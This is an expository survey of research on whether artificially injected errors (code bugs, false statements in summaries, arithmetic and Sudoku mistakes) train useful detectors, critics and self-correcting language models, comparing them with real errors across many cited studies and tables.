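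$$\max_{\phi} \min_{\theta} \; E_{s}\, E_{r \sim S_{\phi}(s)} \left[ L_{\theta}(s, r) \right]$$

Here $s$ is a function, $r$ is a change that the selector $S_\phi$ draws for it, and $L_\theta$ is the detector's loss after that change. The selector's weights are $\phi$, and the detector's are $\theta$. Trying every change would take too long, so the selector draws five per function and learns to prefer the one that gives the detector the highest loss.

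The researchers compared this with random selection on 2,374 real bugs from Python packages. They also tested whether the detectors accepted the corrected versions of those bugs. The figures are percentages:

| Bugs in training | Random test bugs repaired | Real bugs repaired | Corrected functions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, a fixed set | 62.4 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Random, new ones throughout training | 69.4 | 21.2 | 47.5 |
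| Selected for difficulty | 69.6 | 24.2 | 32.9 |

Selecting hard bugs improved the repair of real bugs by 3 points but made almost no difference on random ones, so a test made of injected bugs would have missed the benefit. It also caused more false alarms, as with simulated misspellings in Chinese. But the detector improved overall, as a combined measure of precision and recall across all thresholds rose from 0.108 to 0.160.

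Nothing in this procedure makes the bugs realistic, because the selector never sees a real bug. Allamanis and colleagues counted the types of bug it chose:

| Type of bug | Real | Random | Selected for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 53.8% | 58.6% | 42.5% |
| Wrong comparison operator | 17.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Swapped arguments | 11.9% | 8.4% | 23.8% |
| Wrong Boolean operator | 8.1% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
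| Wrong literal (a fixed number or true/false value) | 3.7% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Wrong arithmetic or other binary operator | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Wrong assignment | 1.9% | 8.5% | 5.3% |

The selected bugs were better for training even though their mix of types was slightly less realistic. About 24% of them would have to change type to match the mix of real bugs, compared with 19% of the random ones.

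An injected change can also be hard to detect because it doesn't introduce a bug. Python's `find` returns -1 when it doesn't find the text, and never anything lower, so changing `x.find(y) == -1` to `x.find(y) <= -1` has no effect. The selector counted such changes as bugs, so the detector learned to give warnings about working code. Changes to default settings caused a similar problem, since a program that retries a request twice instead of once isn't necessarily wrong.

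He and colleagues tested BugLab's bugs in their two-phase training, using the same kind of network for both methods of injection. Each cell gives precision and recall:

| Training | Wrong variable | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|
| Random bugs only | 1.31 / 36.31 | 5.59 / 42.57 |
| BugLab's bugs only | 1.16 / 50.60 | 3.10 / 55.60 |
| Random bugs, then real ones | 57.14 / 1.19 | 44.62 / 11.81 |
| BugLab's bugs, then real ones | 66.67 / 0.60 | 51.80 / 32.18 |

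Neither kind of injected bug produced a precise detector by itself. After training on real bugs, BugLab's version found 158 of 491 wrong operators, while the version that started with random bugs found 58. For wrong variables, the last two rows are based on only four and two bugs found, too few to tell which method is better.

Difficulty may not fully explain the gain on operators. BugLab kept producing new bugs during about six days of training, while the random bugs were a fixed set. Allamanis and colleagues found that switching from a fixed set to new random bugs helped by itself. Some of the 158 may also be unconventional comparisons such as `x == None`.

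### Bugs modelled on real mistakes

*DeepMutants* (2021) attributes poor results on real code mainly to unrealistic training bugs. It reports better detection on several realistic tests after injecting bugs that fit the surrounding code.

SemSeed, which Patra and Pradel published in 2021, copies real bugs more directly. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) describes how SemSeed reverses real corrections and replaces the names and fixed values with placeholders. If a programmer corrected `i <= n` to `i < n`, for example, the reversed pattern can turn another `<` into `<=`. The data consist of 3,600 corrections from 100 JavaScript projects. He et al. argue that a detector loses information when it learns from such patterns, and that training on the real bugs themselves is better.

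Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, trained a corrector on both real errors and imitations of them. They worked on a simpler problem, Python code with syntax errors, where the parser (the program that reads code before it runs) can tell whether a repair succeeded. Their method has four steps:

1. A corrector trained on randomly damaged code tries to repair about 23,000 real broken snippets.
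2. The parser checks the results, and every successful repair becomes a training pair.
3. A second network, the breaker, learns from these pairs how to turn good code into broken code.
4. The breaker damages more good code, the parser confirms that the result is broken, and the corrector trains on both the real and the generated errors.

They went through this cycle twice. The table gives the share of real errors repaired in a separate test:

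| Training | All errors | Parentheses | Indentation | Other syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random damage | 62.0% | 87.7% | 39.4% | 70.5% |
| Random damage, then real errors | 88.6% | 92.4% | 83.7% | 92.0% |
| Random damage, then real and generated errors | 90.5% | 94.2% | 85.9% | 93.5% |

Only 1.9 points of the 28.5-point gain come from the generated errors, and the rest comes from training on real errors. For C programs written by students, the corrector was first trained on synthetic errors designed to look like common mistakes. Training on real errors then raised its score from 66.1% to 70.5%, and adding the breaker's errors raised it to 71.7%.

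The results for indentation show that random damage lacks the paired changes typical of human mistakes, one where the indentation begins and a matching one where it ends. Random edits can produce such a pair but almost never do.

Realistic generated errors may help more when the corrector can't also train on real ones. Yasunaga and Liang report that their method is 10% better than back-translation, which trains the corrector only on generated errors and doesn't check them. If they mean percentage points, the corrector trained with back-translation repaired about 80% of errors, compared with 62% for the one trained on random damage.

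The scoring is lenient, since a repair counts as successful if the code parses and differs little from the broken version, even if it isn't what the programmer meant. The method also relies on the parser to confirm repairs, and no comparable program can check whether a function uses the right variable.

### Injected bugs for coding agents

Recent work mostly trains *coding agents*, language models that can search a project, edit its files and run its tests. An agent usually receives a report of what is going wrong and has to repair it. It doesn't have to decide whether there is a bug at all, so the base-rate problem that ruined the detectors hardly arises. (It does arise for critics, models that review code, which developers have trained on bugs inserted into model-written code.)

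Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, injected about 50,000 bugs into 128 Python projects and kept only those that made a test fail. A strong model then tried to repair some of them, and a smaller model learned from recordings of the successful attempts. The researchers compared four ways of making bugs, with 507 recordings for each. The score is the share of issues solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 projects:

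| How the bugs were made | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| A language model inserted a bug on request | 5.7% (± 1.5) |
| A program made random changes, such as removing a condition | 8.6% (± 1.8) |
| A language model rewrote a function from its description | 8.8% (± 1.7) |
| A language model undid a real change to the project | 9.2% (± 1.7) |

Undone real changes had no measurable advantage over random ones. The difference is about three issues, well within the margins of error, even though undone changes are the closest of the four to the issues in the test. They aren't a perfect stand-in for real bugs, since developers also change code to add features.

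The recordings may explain this. A detector only learns what bugs look like, whereas the recordings show how to search for a fault, reproduce it, edit the code and test the result, and much of that is the same whatever the bug is.

Yang and colleagues also found no benefit from harder bugs. Models trained on sets with difficulty ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 solved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of the issues, respectively. Spreading the same number of recordings over more projects helped, which suggests that variety in the surrounding code matters more here than the bugs themselves.

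Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, argue that it matters whether a bug is intentional. They asked an agent to add a feature to a project and kept the result if it accidentally broke an existing test. For comparison, they also asked the agent to insert subtle bugs on purpose. They first trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,621 recorded repairs, then added about 1,200 more from one source:

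| Source of the additional repairs | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Bugs inserted on purpose | 49.9% |
| More bugs from SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| More bugs from undone human changes | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs from new features | 51.9% |

The accidental bugs did best, but they beat undone human changes by only about six issues. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same training lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. The initial training had already included SWE-smith's bugs and undone human changes, so the accidental bugs may have helped partly because they were new. Novelty alone isn't enough, though, because the bugs inserted on purpose were also new and didn't improve the score.

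The accidental bugs arise realistically, as mistakes a model made while trying to write working code, but they are much larger than the real issues. The faulty changes affected 4.2 files on average and added a net 416 lines, compared with 1.2 files and 6 lines for the real issues. The test issues also come from projects that people wrote.

Studies also disagree on whether injected bugs are as useful as real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained the same model separately on SWE-smith's bugs and on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real issues. The model did slightly worse with SWE-smith, and the paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite. Their model solved 28.2% of issues after training on 500 recordings from SWE-smith, while an earlier model trained on 491 from SWE-Gym solved 20.6%. But the earlier model used different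 agent software, and the two collections cover different projects, so neither comparison isolates the effect of real bugs.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, made the most thorough attempt so far to imitate real bugs. They trained a model on 13,407 real corrections from 688 projects, reversed so that it learned to turn correct code into faulty code. Software engineers then compared each injected bug with a real one from the same code and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter. They chose the injected bug in 55.9% of cases, and in 61.2% when the model first described the bug in words. If the injected bugs were perfect imitations, engineers would choose them about 50% of the time, so they were probably judging how typical a bug looked, which isn't quite the same as whether it was real.

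The injected bugs from the second version were also harder to repair than real ones. Four coding agents repaired 17 to 37% of them, compared with 70 to 97% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues tested agents on their bugs but did not train agents on them. If Yang and colleagues' results carry over, such training may offer little advantage over training on random edits, because neither difficulty nor similarity to real changes made a measurable difference in their study.

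## Do injected false statements train detectors of real language-model errors?

A language model that summarises an article can write a fluent sentence that the article doesn't support. Researchers usually call these errors *hallucinations*. Even a true statement counts as an error here if the model added it from memory and the article never mentions it. To catch these errors, a detector has to check whether the article supports every statement in the summary.

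Real examples are hard to collect because someone has to check each summary against the whole article, and people often disagree about the result. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tried to get labels from online workers but found the labels too unreliable, so they trained their detector, FactCC, on injected errors instead.

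### False statements made by rule

Kryściński and colleagues first studied what summarisers get wrong, which was mostly names, numbers and pronouns. They then wrote a program that picks a random sentence from a news article and changes one detail:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Name | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
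| Number | a lien of $12.6 million | a lien of $3.45 million |
| Pronoun | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |

The program picks the new name or number at random from the same article. For correct examples, it uses the original sentence or a paraphrase made by round-trip translation. The injected errors resemble real ones in kind, but the method does not make their frequencies or contexts realistic.

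Some real errors come from combining information from two sentences. One article reported that the mother of a quadriplegic man left in the woods could not yet be extradited, and the next sentence gave her name, Nyia Parler. A summariser produced "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41, left in woods for days can not be extradited," which merges the mother and the son. No single swap in either sentence would produce this error.

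FactCC is a BERT network trained on about a million of these examples, half of them false. Kryściński and colleagues tested it on 503 sentences from summaries generated by ten models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on false sentences, was 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same network scored only about 52% when trained instead on a large collection of claims for either logical inference or fact checking. Injected errors from the right kind of text were thus much more useful than these existing collections. Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to notice but hard to write as rules.

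### Two news collections with different errors

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compares these rules with two alternatives. The first uses a model's tenth-best paraphrase of a correct summary. This is more likely to contain a mistake than the model's best paraphrase, and any mistake is one that a text-generating model actually made. The second is a set of 2,000 summaries, mostly written by models, in which people highlighted the unsupported words.

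The tests used two collections of news. Summaries in CNN/DailyMail stay close to the wording of the article, while those in XSum condense a BBC article into one sentence, usually in new words. Goyal and Durrett made separate injected errors for each collection. The table gives balanced accuracy for the detector design that did best with human labels, except that the 55.9 is the best result of any design:

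| Training errors | Examples | New injected errors (CNN/DailyMail, XSum) | Real errors, CNN/DailyMail | Real errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | about 50,000 | 95.4, 94.3 | 76.7 | 51.2 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 40,000 | 97.3, 97.1 | 72.1 | 53.0 |
| Human-labelled XSum summaries | 2,000 | not tested | 55.9 | 78.7 |

Detectors trained on either kind of injected error were nearly perfect on more errors of that kind. On real errors, they were moderately good for CNN/DailyMail and hardly better than guessing for XSum.

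Goyal and Durrett attribute this to the different errors that summarisers make in each collection. In 100 XSum summaries by the model BART, 60% of the errors introduced information that wasn't in the article. In CNN/DailyMail, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences incorrectly. For example, one summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Rules that take replacements from the article can't add information that isn't in it, so they cover XSum errors poorly.

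Poor coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the paraphrasing model can add new information and training on its errors didn't work for XSum either. Another likely cause is incorrect labels. XSum uses each article's first sentence as the reference summary, and Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of these summaries contain something the rest of the article doesn't support. A detector trained with these summaries labeled as correct learns to accept invented details. Testing it on new injected errors won't reveal the problem, because those examples have the same incorrect labels.

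Training on the 2,000 human-labelled summaries worked far better on XSum than training on 20 times as many injected errors. Some of that advantage probably arises because the test summaries and their labels come from the same collection as the human-labelled training data. Detailed labels also helped, since a detector trained on highlighted words scored 78.7, compared with 65.6 for one trained only on whether each human-labelled summary was right or wrong. But injected errors come with the same detail automatically, so label detail doesn't explain why the rules failed.

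Detectors trained on real XSum errors did poorly on CNN/DailyMail, where the best scored 55.9. Training on injected errors made for CNN/DailyMail gave a score about 20 points higher. A developer may therefore do better with injected errors from the target task than with real errors from a different one.

Even then, researchers need some real errors to decide when to stop training. On CNN/DailyMail, accuracy on injected errors rose steadily during training, while accuracy on real errors fluctuated a lot. Goyal and Durrett, like Kryściński and colleagues, used a separate set of labelled real summaries to choose the best version of each detector.

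### A model's own errors against edited text

The detectors above read only text. A *probe* is a small classifier that instead reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) compared probes trained on a model's own errors with probes trained on injected ones.

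The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 summarised news, answered in conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from lists of attributes. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each response. The method of injecting errors differed by task. For news, people had edited correct summaries to make them false. For conversations, ChatGPT changed the given fact so that a correct response no longer matched it, and the researchers fixed its unsuccessful attempts. For restaurants, a program removed attributes from the list or replaced them with random ones.

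The scores are F1 on whole responses. "Guessing" means flagging responses at random, at the rate that gives the best F1:

| Task | Trained and tested on own errors | Trained on injected, tested on own errors | Guessing on own errors | Trained and tested on injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

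Training on injected errors was worse in all three tasks. In the restaurant task, the probe found injected errors almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on real ones. The injected restaurant errors were also the most random of the three sets, while the news errors, which gave the largest gain over guessing, were written by people. This pattern is consistent with realism helping, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

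The reverse transfer worked better in two of the tasks. Probes trained on Llama's own errors scored 0.90 on injected errors in conversations and 0.94 in restaurant descriptions, but only 0.17 in news. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the news editors and their own annotators may have followed different instructions about what counts as an error.

Such differences in labelling probably explain part of the other gaps too. A professional annotator who had studied the training labels scored 0.55 on the news summaries, below the probe's 0.75. The probe may have learned the annotators' habits as well as how to recognise errors, and a probe trained on edited text could not learn those habits. Llama also wrote all the responses with real errors, while people wrote most of the text in the injected data, and that alone could make the activations differ. A cleaner experiment would insert errors into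 Llama's own correct responses and have the same annotators label everything.

### Critics trained on inserted bugs

OpenAI did insert errors into a model's own output, in work on critics for program code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from this procedure:

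1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and describes it as a reviewer would.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, a rule that the researchers didn't strictly enforce.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code.
4. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learns to write critiques that this model rates highly.

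McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on real bugs that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had noticed during ordinary work. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 62.8% of the time on real ones.

That drop doesn't directly measure how much ability CriticGPT loses on real bugs, because the real bugs were easier for the human reviewers. A person had already caught every real bug in the test, whereas contractors had deliberately made the inserted ones hard to find. The test also excludes the real bugs that people tend to miss, where a critic would be most useful.

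Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT is more informative because ChatGPT is also a model, not a person. The final version of CriticGPT uses a search procedure to choose among critiques. Without it, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on real bugs than on inserted ones. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, as expected from the noisy-channel argument. The search procedure favours longer critiques that still get a high rating, and it improved the results on both kinds of bug. Contractors preferred CriticGPT with search to ChatGPT on real bugs 62.7% of the time.

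Training on inserted bugs still helped. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both inserted and real bugs, according to automatic ratings by GPT-4. They suspect the difference comes from the quality of the rankings, because contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew of a specific bug it should mention. If they are right, inserted bugs help largely because contractors know what a critique should find, rather than because the bugs resemble real ones. The critics trained without inserted bugs may also have had less data, because most of the collected code had been altered.

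CriticGPT also found errors outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not about code, that a person had rated "flawless". Contractors judged that 24% of the answers it flagged deserved a substantially lower rating. A second contractor working without critiques gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but flagging answers at random would not have quadrupled the rate.

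Critiques from an early critic didn't significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult programming problems from competitions. The contractors saw two solutions written by a model, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had to pick the one that passed. The researchers had generated many solutions to find these pairs, so the failures were real but unusually hard to spot.

### Labelling real errors without people

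Developers of a new application may have almost no real errors to train on. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) defends injected errors for this reason and adds that some are subtle enough to mimic real ones. Another option is to use the model's real errors and label them automatically.

Ryo Kamoi, a researcher at Penn State University, outlined such a plan in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM. Researchers would pick tasks in which a program can easily recognise mistakes, collect a model's responses and label them automatically. The hope is that a detector trained on these labels will also find errors in other tasks.

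*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi et al., 2025) applies the idea to formal logic and mathematical proofs. Suppose a model reasons that A implies B, that B is true, and that A must therefore be true. The program Z3 can determine that the last step doesn't follow, since B could be true while A is false. A similar program, Isabelle, checks the proofs. The labels from these checks are used to train a *process reward model*, a detector that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In the logic tasks, Z3 checks each step independently, so a step that follows from an earlier mistake would presumably count as correct.

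This approach makes the errors realistic but the tasks unrealistic, because few people ask a chatbot for proofs in formal notation. According to *VeriBound* (2026), Kamoi and colleagues observed that their detectors also work on other tasks but offered no theory of why. The approach is harder to apply to summaries because no program can reliably determine whether the source supports a sentence.

For such tasks, developers can provoke errors instead of inserting them. Belikova and Rykov (2026) call the results "semi-natural" in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination tests. For instance, to build the dataset PsiloQA, developers withheld the text that a model needed to answer a question, and the model often made something up. The model words such errors itself, but Belikova and Rykov warn that the data contains too many of the errors that the chosen trick provokes. A detector trained on it might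 learn to recognise answers given without evidence but still miss a summary that treats two people as one.

### Errors made by newer models

Developers replace their models often, so a detector is more useful if it also works on the next model. The available results are fairly encouraging for different models from the same period, but less so for newer ones.

Goyal and Durrett tested transfer between four XSum summarisers. They trained one detector on labelled summaries from all sources and another without any from the summariser in the test:

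| Summariser | Its own errors included in training | Only other sources |
|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 79.6 | 82.3 |
| PTGEN | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| TConvS2S | 76.7 | 74.1 |
| TranS2S | 84.5 | 85.3 |

Leaving out the summariser's own errors made no consistent difference, but all four summarisers had trained on the same articles and reference summaries, so they probably made similar mistakes. The labelled collection also appears to contain several summaries of each article, so the detector may have already seen the test articles with other summaries and remembered which facts the articles supported.

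CH-Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, using FactCC on summaries by Llama 2, a model from 2023. Its F1 was 0.51, the same as in its original test, but errors were about twice as common in the new summaries, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Guessing gives 0.43 on the Llama summaries and about 0.25 on data where 14% of the sentences are false, the rate Goyal and Durrett give for the original validation data. So FactCC's lead over guessing shrank from roughly 0.26 to 0.08. An earlier detector by Goyal and Durrett scored 0.53. Newer errors don't explain all of FactCC's decline, since the Llama test scores whole summaries instead of single sentences, and the professional annotator reached only 0.55 on it.

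ChatGPT scored 0.63 on the same summaries with a simple prompt and no training on labelled errors. Current models are much stronger, so a specially trained detector now has to beat a prompted model.

Probes don't need access to the model that made the error. CH-Wang and colleagues also had the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 read the 13-billion model's responses, and probes on their activations worked about equally well. *Grounding Probes* (2026) develops this approach by using a separate "observer" model to read responses from several other models, and it checks the results for each. A developer can therefore keep the same observer and probe when the model being checked changes, but replacing the observer requires a new probe.

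These probes were trained and tested on separate parts of RAGTruth, a collection of real errors from 2024, so the results provide little evidence about models released since then. *Grounding Probes* also acknowledges that both parts follow the same annotation rules, so a good score can't show whether a probe recognises unsupported statements or the annotators' conventions. The probes performed worst on summarisation.

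RAGTruth is still a harder test than many injected errors. *PARALLAX* (2026), which tries to separate real detection from side effects of how a test was built, reports that several methods that need extra model runs perform near chance on RAGTruth. Belikova and Rykov add that more training on labelled errors often improves a detector on familiar data but makes it transfer less well to other models and subjects. Real errors from a current model may therefore be the best training data for checking that model but not for checking its successor.

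## Can a language model learn to correct its own mistakes from injected ones?

A language model writes the solution to a maths problem in steps, each building on the ones before it. To correct itself, it has to notice a mistake in a solution it is still writing. Researchers who teach cars to drive by imitation met a similar problem earlier. Recordings of good driving show the road only from the middle of the lane, so a car that drifts towards the edge hasn't learned how to get back.

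### How small mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse how bad this can get. They study a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each situation, which learns by copying an expert. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert gets into. If a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs at most 1, the total cost $J$ satisfies

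$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The probability of at least one slip is at most $T\epsilon$, and a slip can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most $T^2\epsilon$.

Some problems really are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but later has to rely on its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes is then

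$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This formula fits a chain of yes/no answers in which one slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip reverses it. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, it gives about 29 wrong answers, compared with one if each slip affected only its own step.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which trains the policy on situations that it gets into itself:

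1. The expert performs the task, and the policy learns to copy the expert's actions.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included, while a program records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. The policy trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any available policy achieves on the collected situations, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a mistake can't be undone, and the bound then grows with $T^2$ again.

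### Practising recovery in a simulator

Practising on real roads is expensive and impractical, so Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained a driving policy in simulators built from recorded drives. One of these simulators is a *world model*, a network that generates the next camera image from the previous images and the car's movement. To provide the correct action for the policy to learn, a planner uses the recording from a few seconds later to work out a path from the simulated car's current position to where the human driver ended up. This path leads back to the lane even if the simulated car has left it. The policy learned to stay in a lane and to change lanes, and the researchers used it in a driver-assistance system on real roads.

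This work inspired Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) to try injected errors on language models in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They describe the driving method as randomly shifting the camera position and teaching the policy to steer back. But Goff and colleagues emphasise that the policy's own actions move the simulated car, so it practises recovering from its own mistakes (on-policy errors). The success in driving is therefore better evidence for DAgger's approach than for injected errors.

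### Injected errors in multiplication and Sudoku

Wu, Kapur and colleagues fine-tuned three small models: Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). The models had to multiply two four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudokus in which there is always a cell with only one possible number left. For both tasks, they had to write out their solutions step by step.

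They trained two versions of each model. One saw only correct solutions. For the other, 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors in random places. In a solution for 1234 × 5678, for example, the injected passage has three steps:

1. The wrong step adds 9872 and 86380 to get 106252, which includes a carry that shouldn't be there.
2. The model admits the error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake."
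3. The right step adds the same numbers to get 96252.

Training rewarded the model for predicting the admission of error and the right step, but not for predicting the wrong step, so the model could learn to react to errors without learning to make them.

To make the errors realistic, the researchers looked at the mistakes of two fine-tuned models and defined six kinds of arithmetic error. Half of the injected errors in additions involved a missing or extra carry, and the others changed one or two digits or added a random number to the result. The researchers picked the frequencies that gave a separate model the highest accuracy, without counting how often models make each kind of error.

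To check whether the injected errors covered the models' real ones, they took 100 solutions with calculation errors from each model. For each solution, they drew 10,000 injected errors for the step where the model first went wrong. The model's exact error appeared among them in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma. This is a generous test, since even an error with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would turn up in 10,000 draws 63% of the time. But for 70% of Qwen's errors, the injector produced exactly the same error more than 15% of the time.

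Despite this, training on injected errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points for every model. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma. Qwen had little room to improve on multiplication, because it already solved 92% of the problems after training on correct solutions alone. Even if it corrected 40% of its remaining errors, its accuracy would rise by only about 3 points. Llama solved 2%, so a lack of room to improve can't explain its small gain.

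Wu, Kapur and colleagues also measured correction directly. They cut off solutions right after the first error and let the model continue. The model *recognised* the error if it admitted a mistake in the next step, and *corrected* it if the step after that was right. They did this with injected errors and with errors that a model had really made:

| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Model's errors |
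|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |

The errors in the last column came from the version of each model that had trained only on correct solutions. They are only approximately on-policy, because the tested version may make somewhat different mistakes.

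The models often recognised an error but failed to correct it. On multiplication, Qwen repeated the original wrong step in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, sometimes just after admitting that the step was wrong. Neither adding randomness to the models' outputs nor giving the admission and the correction more weight in training closed the gap between injected and real errors.

### What the experiment leaves open

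Wu, Kapur and colleagues conclude that good coverage isn't enough and that training errors have to match the model's own errors much more closely. They think this helps explain why *reinforcement learning* has worked better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Because the model produces these attempts itself, the errors in training are always its own.

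The experiment only partly supports this explanation. The researchers measured coverage for multiplication but not for Sudoku, where Qwen's recognition fell furthest. Their Sudoku injector mixes illegal moves with moves in cells where several numbers were still possible. When they injected only illegal moves, the model didn't learn to correct errors at all, so the choice of errors matters in Sudoku. The mixture may still miss mistakes that the models make.

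They also didn't train a version on random errors, so it isn't clear whether the realistic ones had any advantage. They didn't try the obvious alternative either, which is supervised training on the model's own errors. A program can check every step in both tasks, so it could find the first wrong step in each of the model's solutions and add the admission and the right step, much as the expert does in DAgger. Without this comparison, or one with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, we can't tell how much better the model's own errors would have been.

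### Errors mark the hard steps

Another explanation is a selection effect. The injector chose steps at random, while a model makes most of its mistakes on steps that are hard for it. Even if an injected error is identical to a real one, it will usually be on a step the model could easily have gotten right.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 90% of steps are easy and the model gets 99.9% of them right, while the other 10% are hard and it gets 60% right. After an error, the model retries the step, and the second attempt is independent of the first.

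- **After a randomly placed error**, the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.
- **After the model's own error**, the step is almost certainly a hard one. The model makes errors on hard steps with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and on easy steps with probability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, so 98% of its errors are on hard steps. The second attempt succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.999 = 0.61.

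The success rate falls from 96% to 61%, even though the model is equally skilled in both cases and the wrong numbers may be the same. If the model tends to repeat a miscalculation, the rate falls below 61%. The model would also recognize fewer of its mistakes, because if it checks a step by redoing it, it will get the same wrong answer and accept it.

The injector reproduced the kinds of error well and their frequencies fairly well, but not the contexts in which they occur. Wu, Kapur and colleagues mention that more complex ways of choosing the error positions didn't help, but they don't describe them. This suggests that better placement wouldn't easily fix the problem. It doesn't rule out the selection effect, because a model that has learned to look for errors on hard steps still needs to get those steps right.

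A model may miss its own errors because they occur at harder steps or because they differ from injected ones. One could test this by injecting errors at exactly the steps where the model goes wrong by itself, and comparing how often it catches them with how often it catches errors injected elsewhere. If the model misses both the injected and the real errors at those steps, the difficulty of the steps explains the misses. If it catches the injected errors but misses the real ones, the two differ in some way other than where they occur.

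### Errors added during pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got much better results with injected errors. They trained models from scratch on program-generated school maths problems, such as working out how many backpacks a school has from a long list of clues. The arithmetic uses only small numbers, so the difficulty is in the order of the steps. A model can compute a quantity only after it has computed everything it depends on, and its most common mistake is to start on a quantity too early.

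The injected errors imitate this mistake. The solution names a quantity that isn't ready, followed by a special marker that means "go back", and then continues correctly. The program picks the quantity uniformly at random from all those that aren't ready, so the errors are of a realistic kind but may not occur with realistic frequency.

Ye and colleagues also tried a cruder method that doesn't require any understanding of the problem. It takes a quantity from a later step of the solution and presents it as the mistake. Sometimes this quantity is ready already, so the "mistake" would have been a perfectly good next step. The table shows average accuracy, which was 91.8% for models trained on correct solutions only:

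| Chance of an error at each step | Carefully designed errors | Crude errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% |

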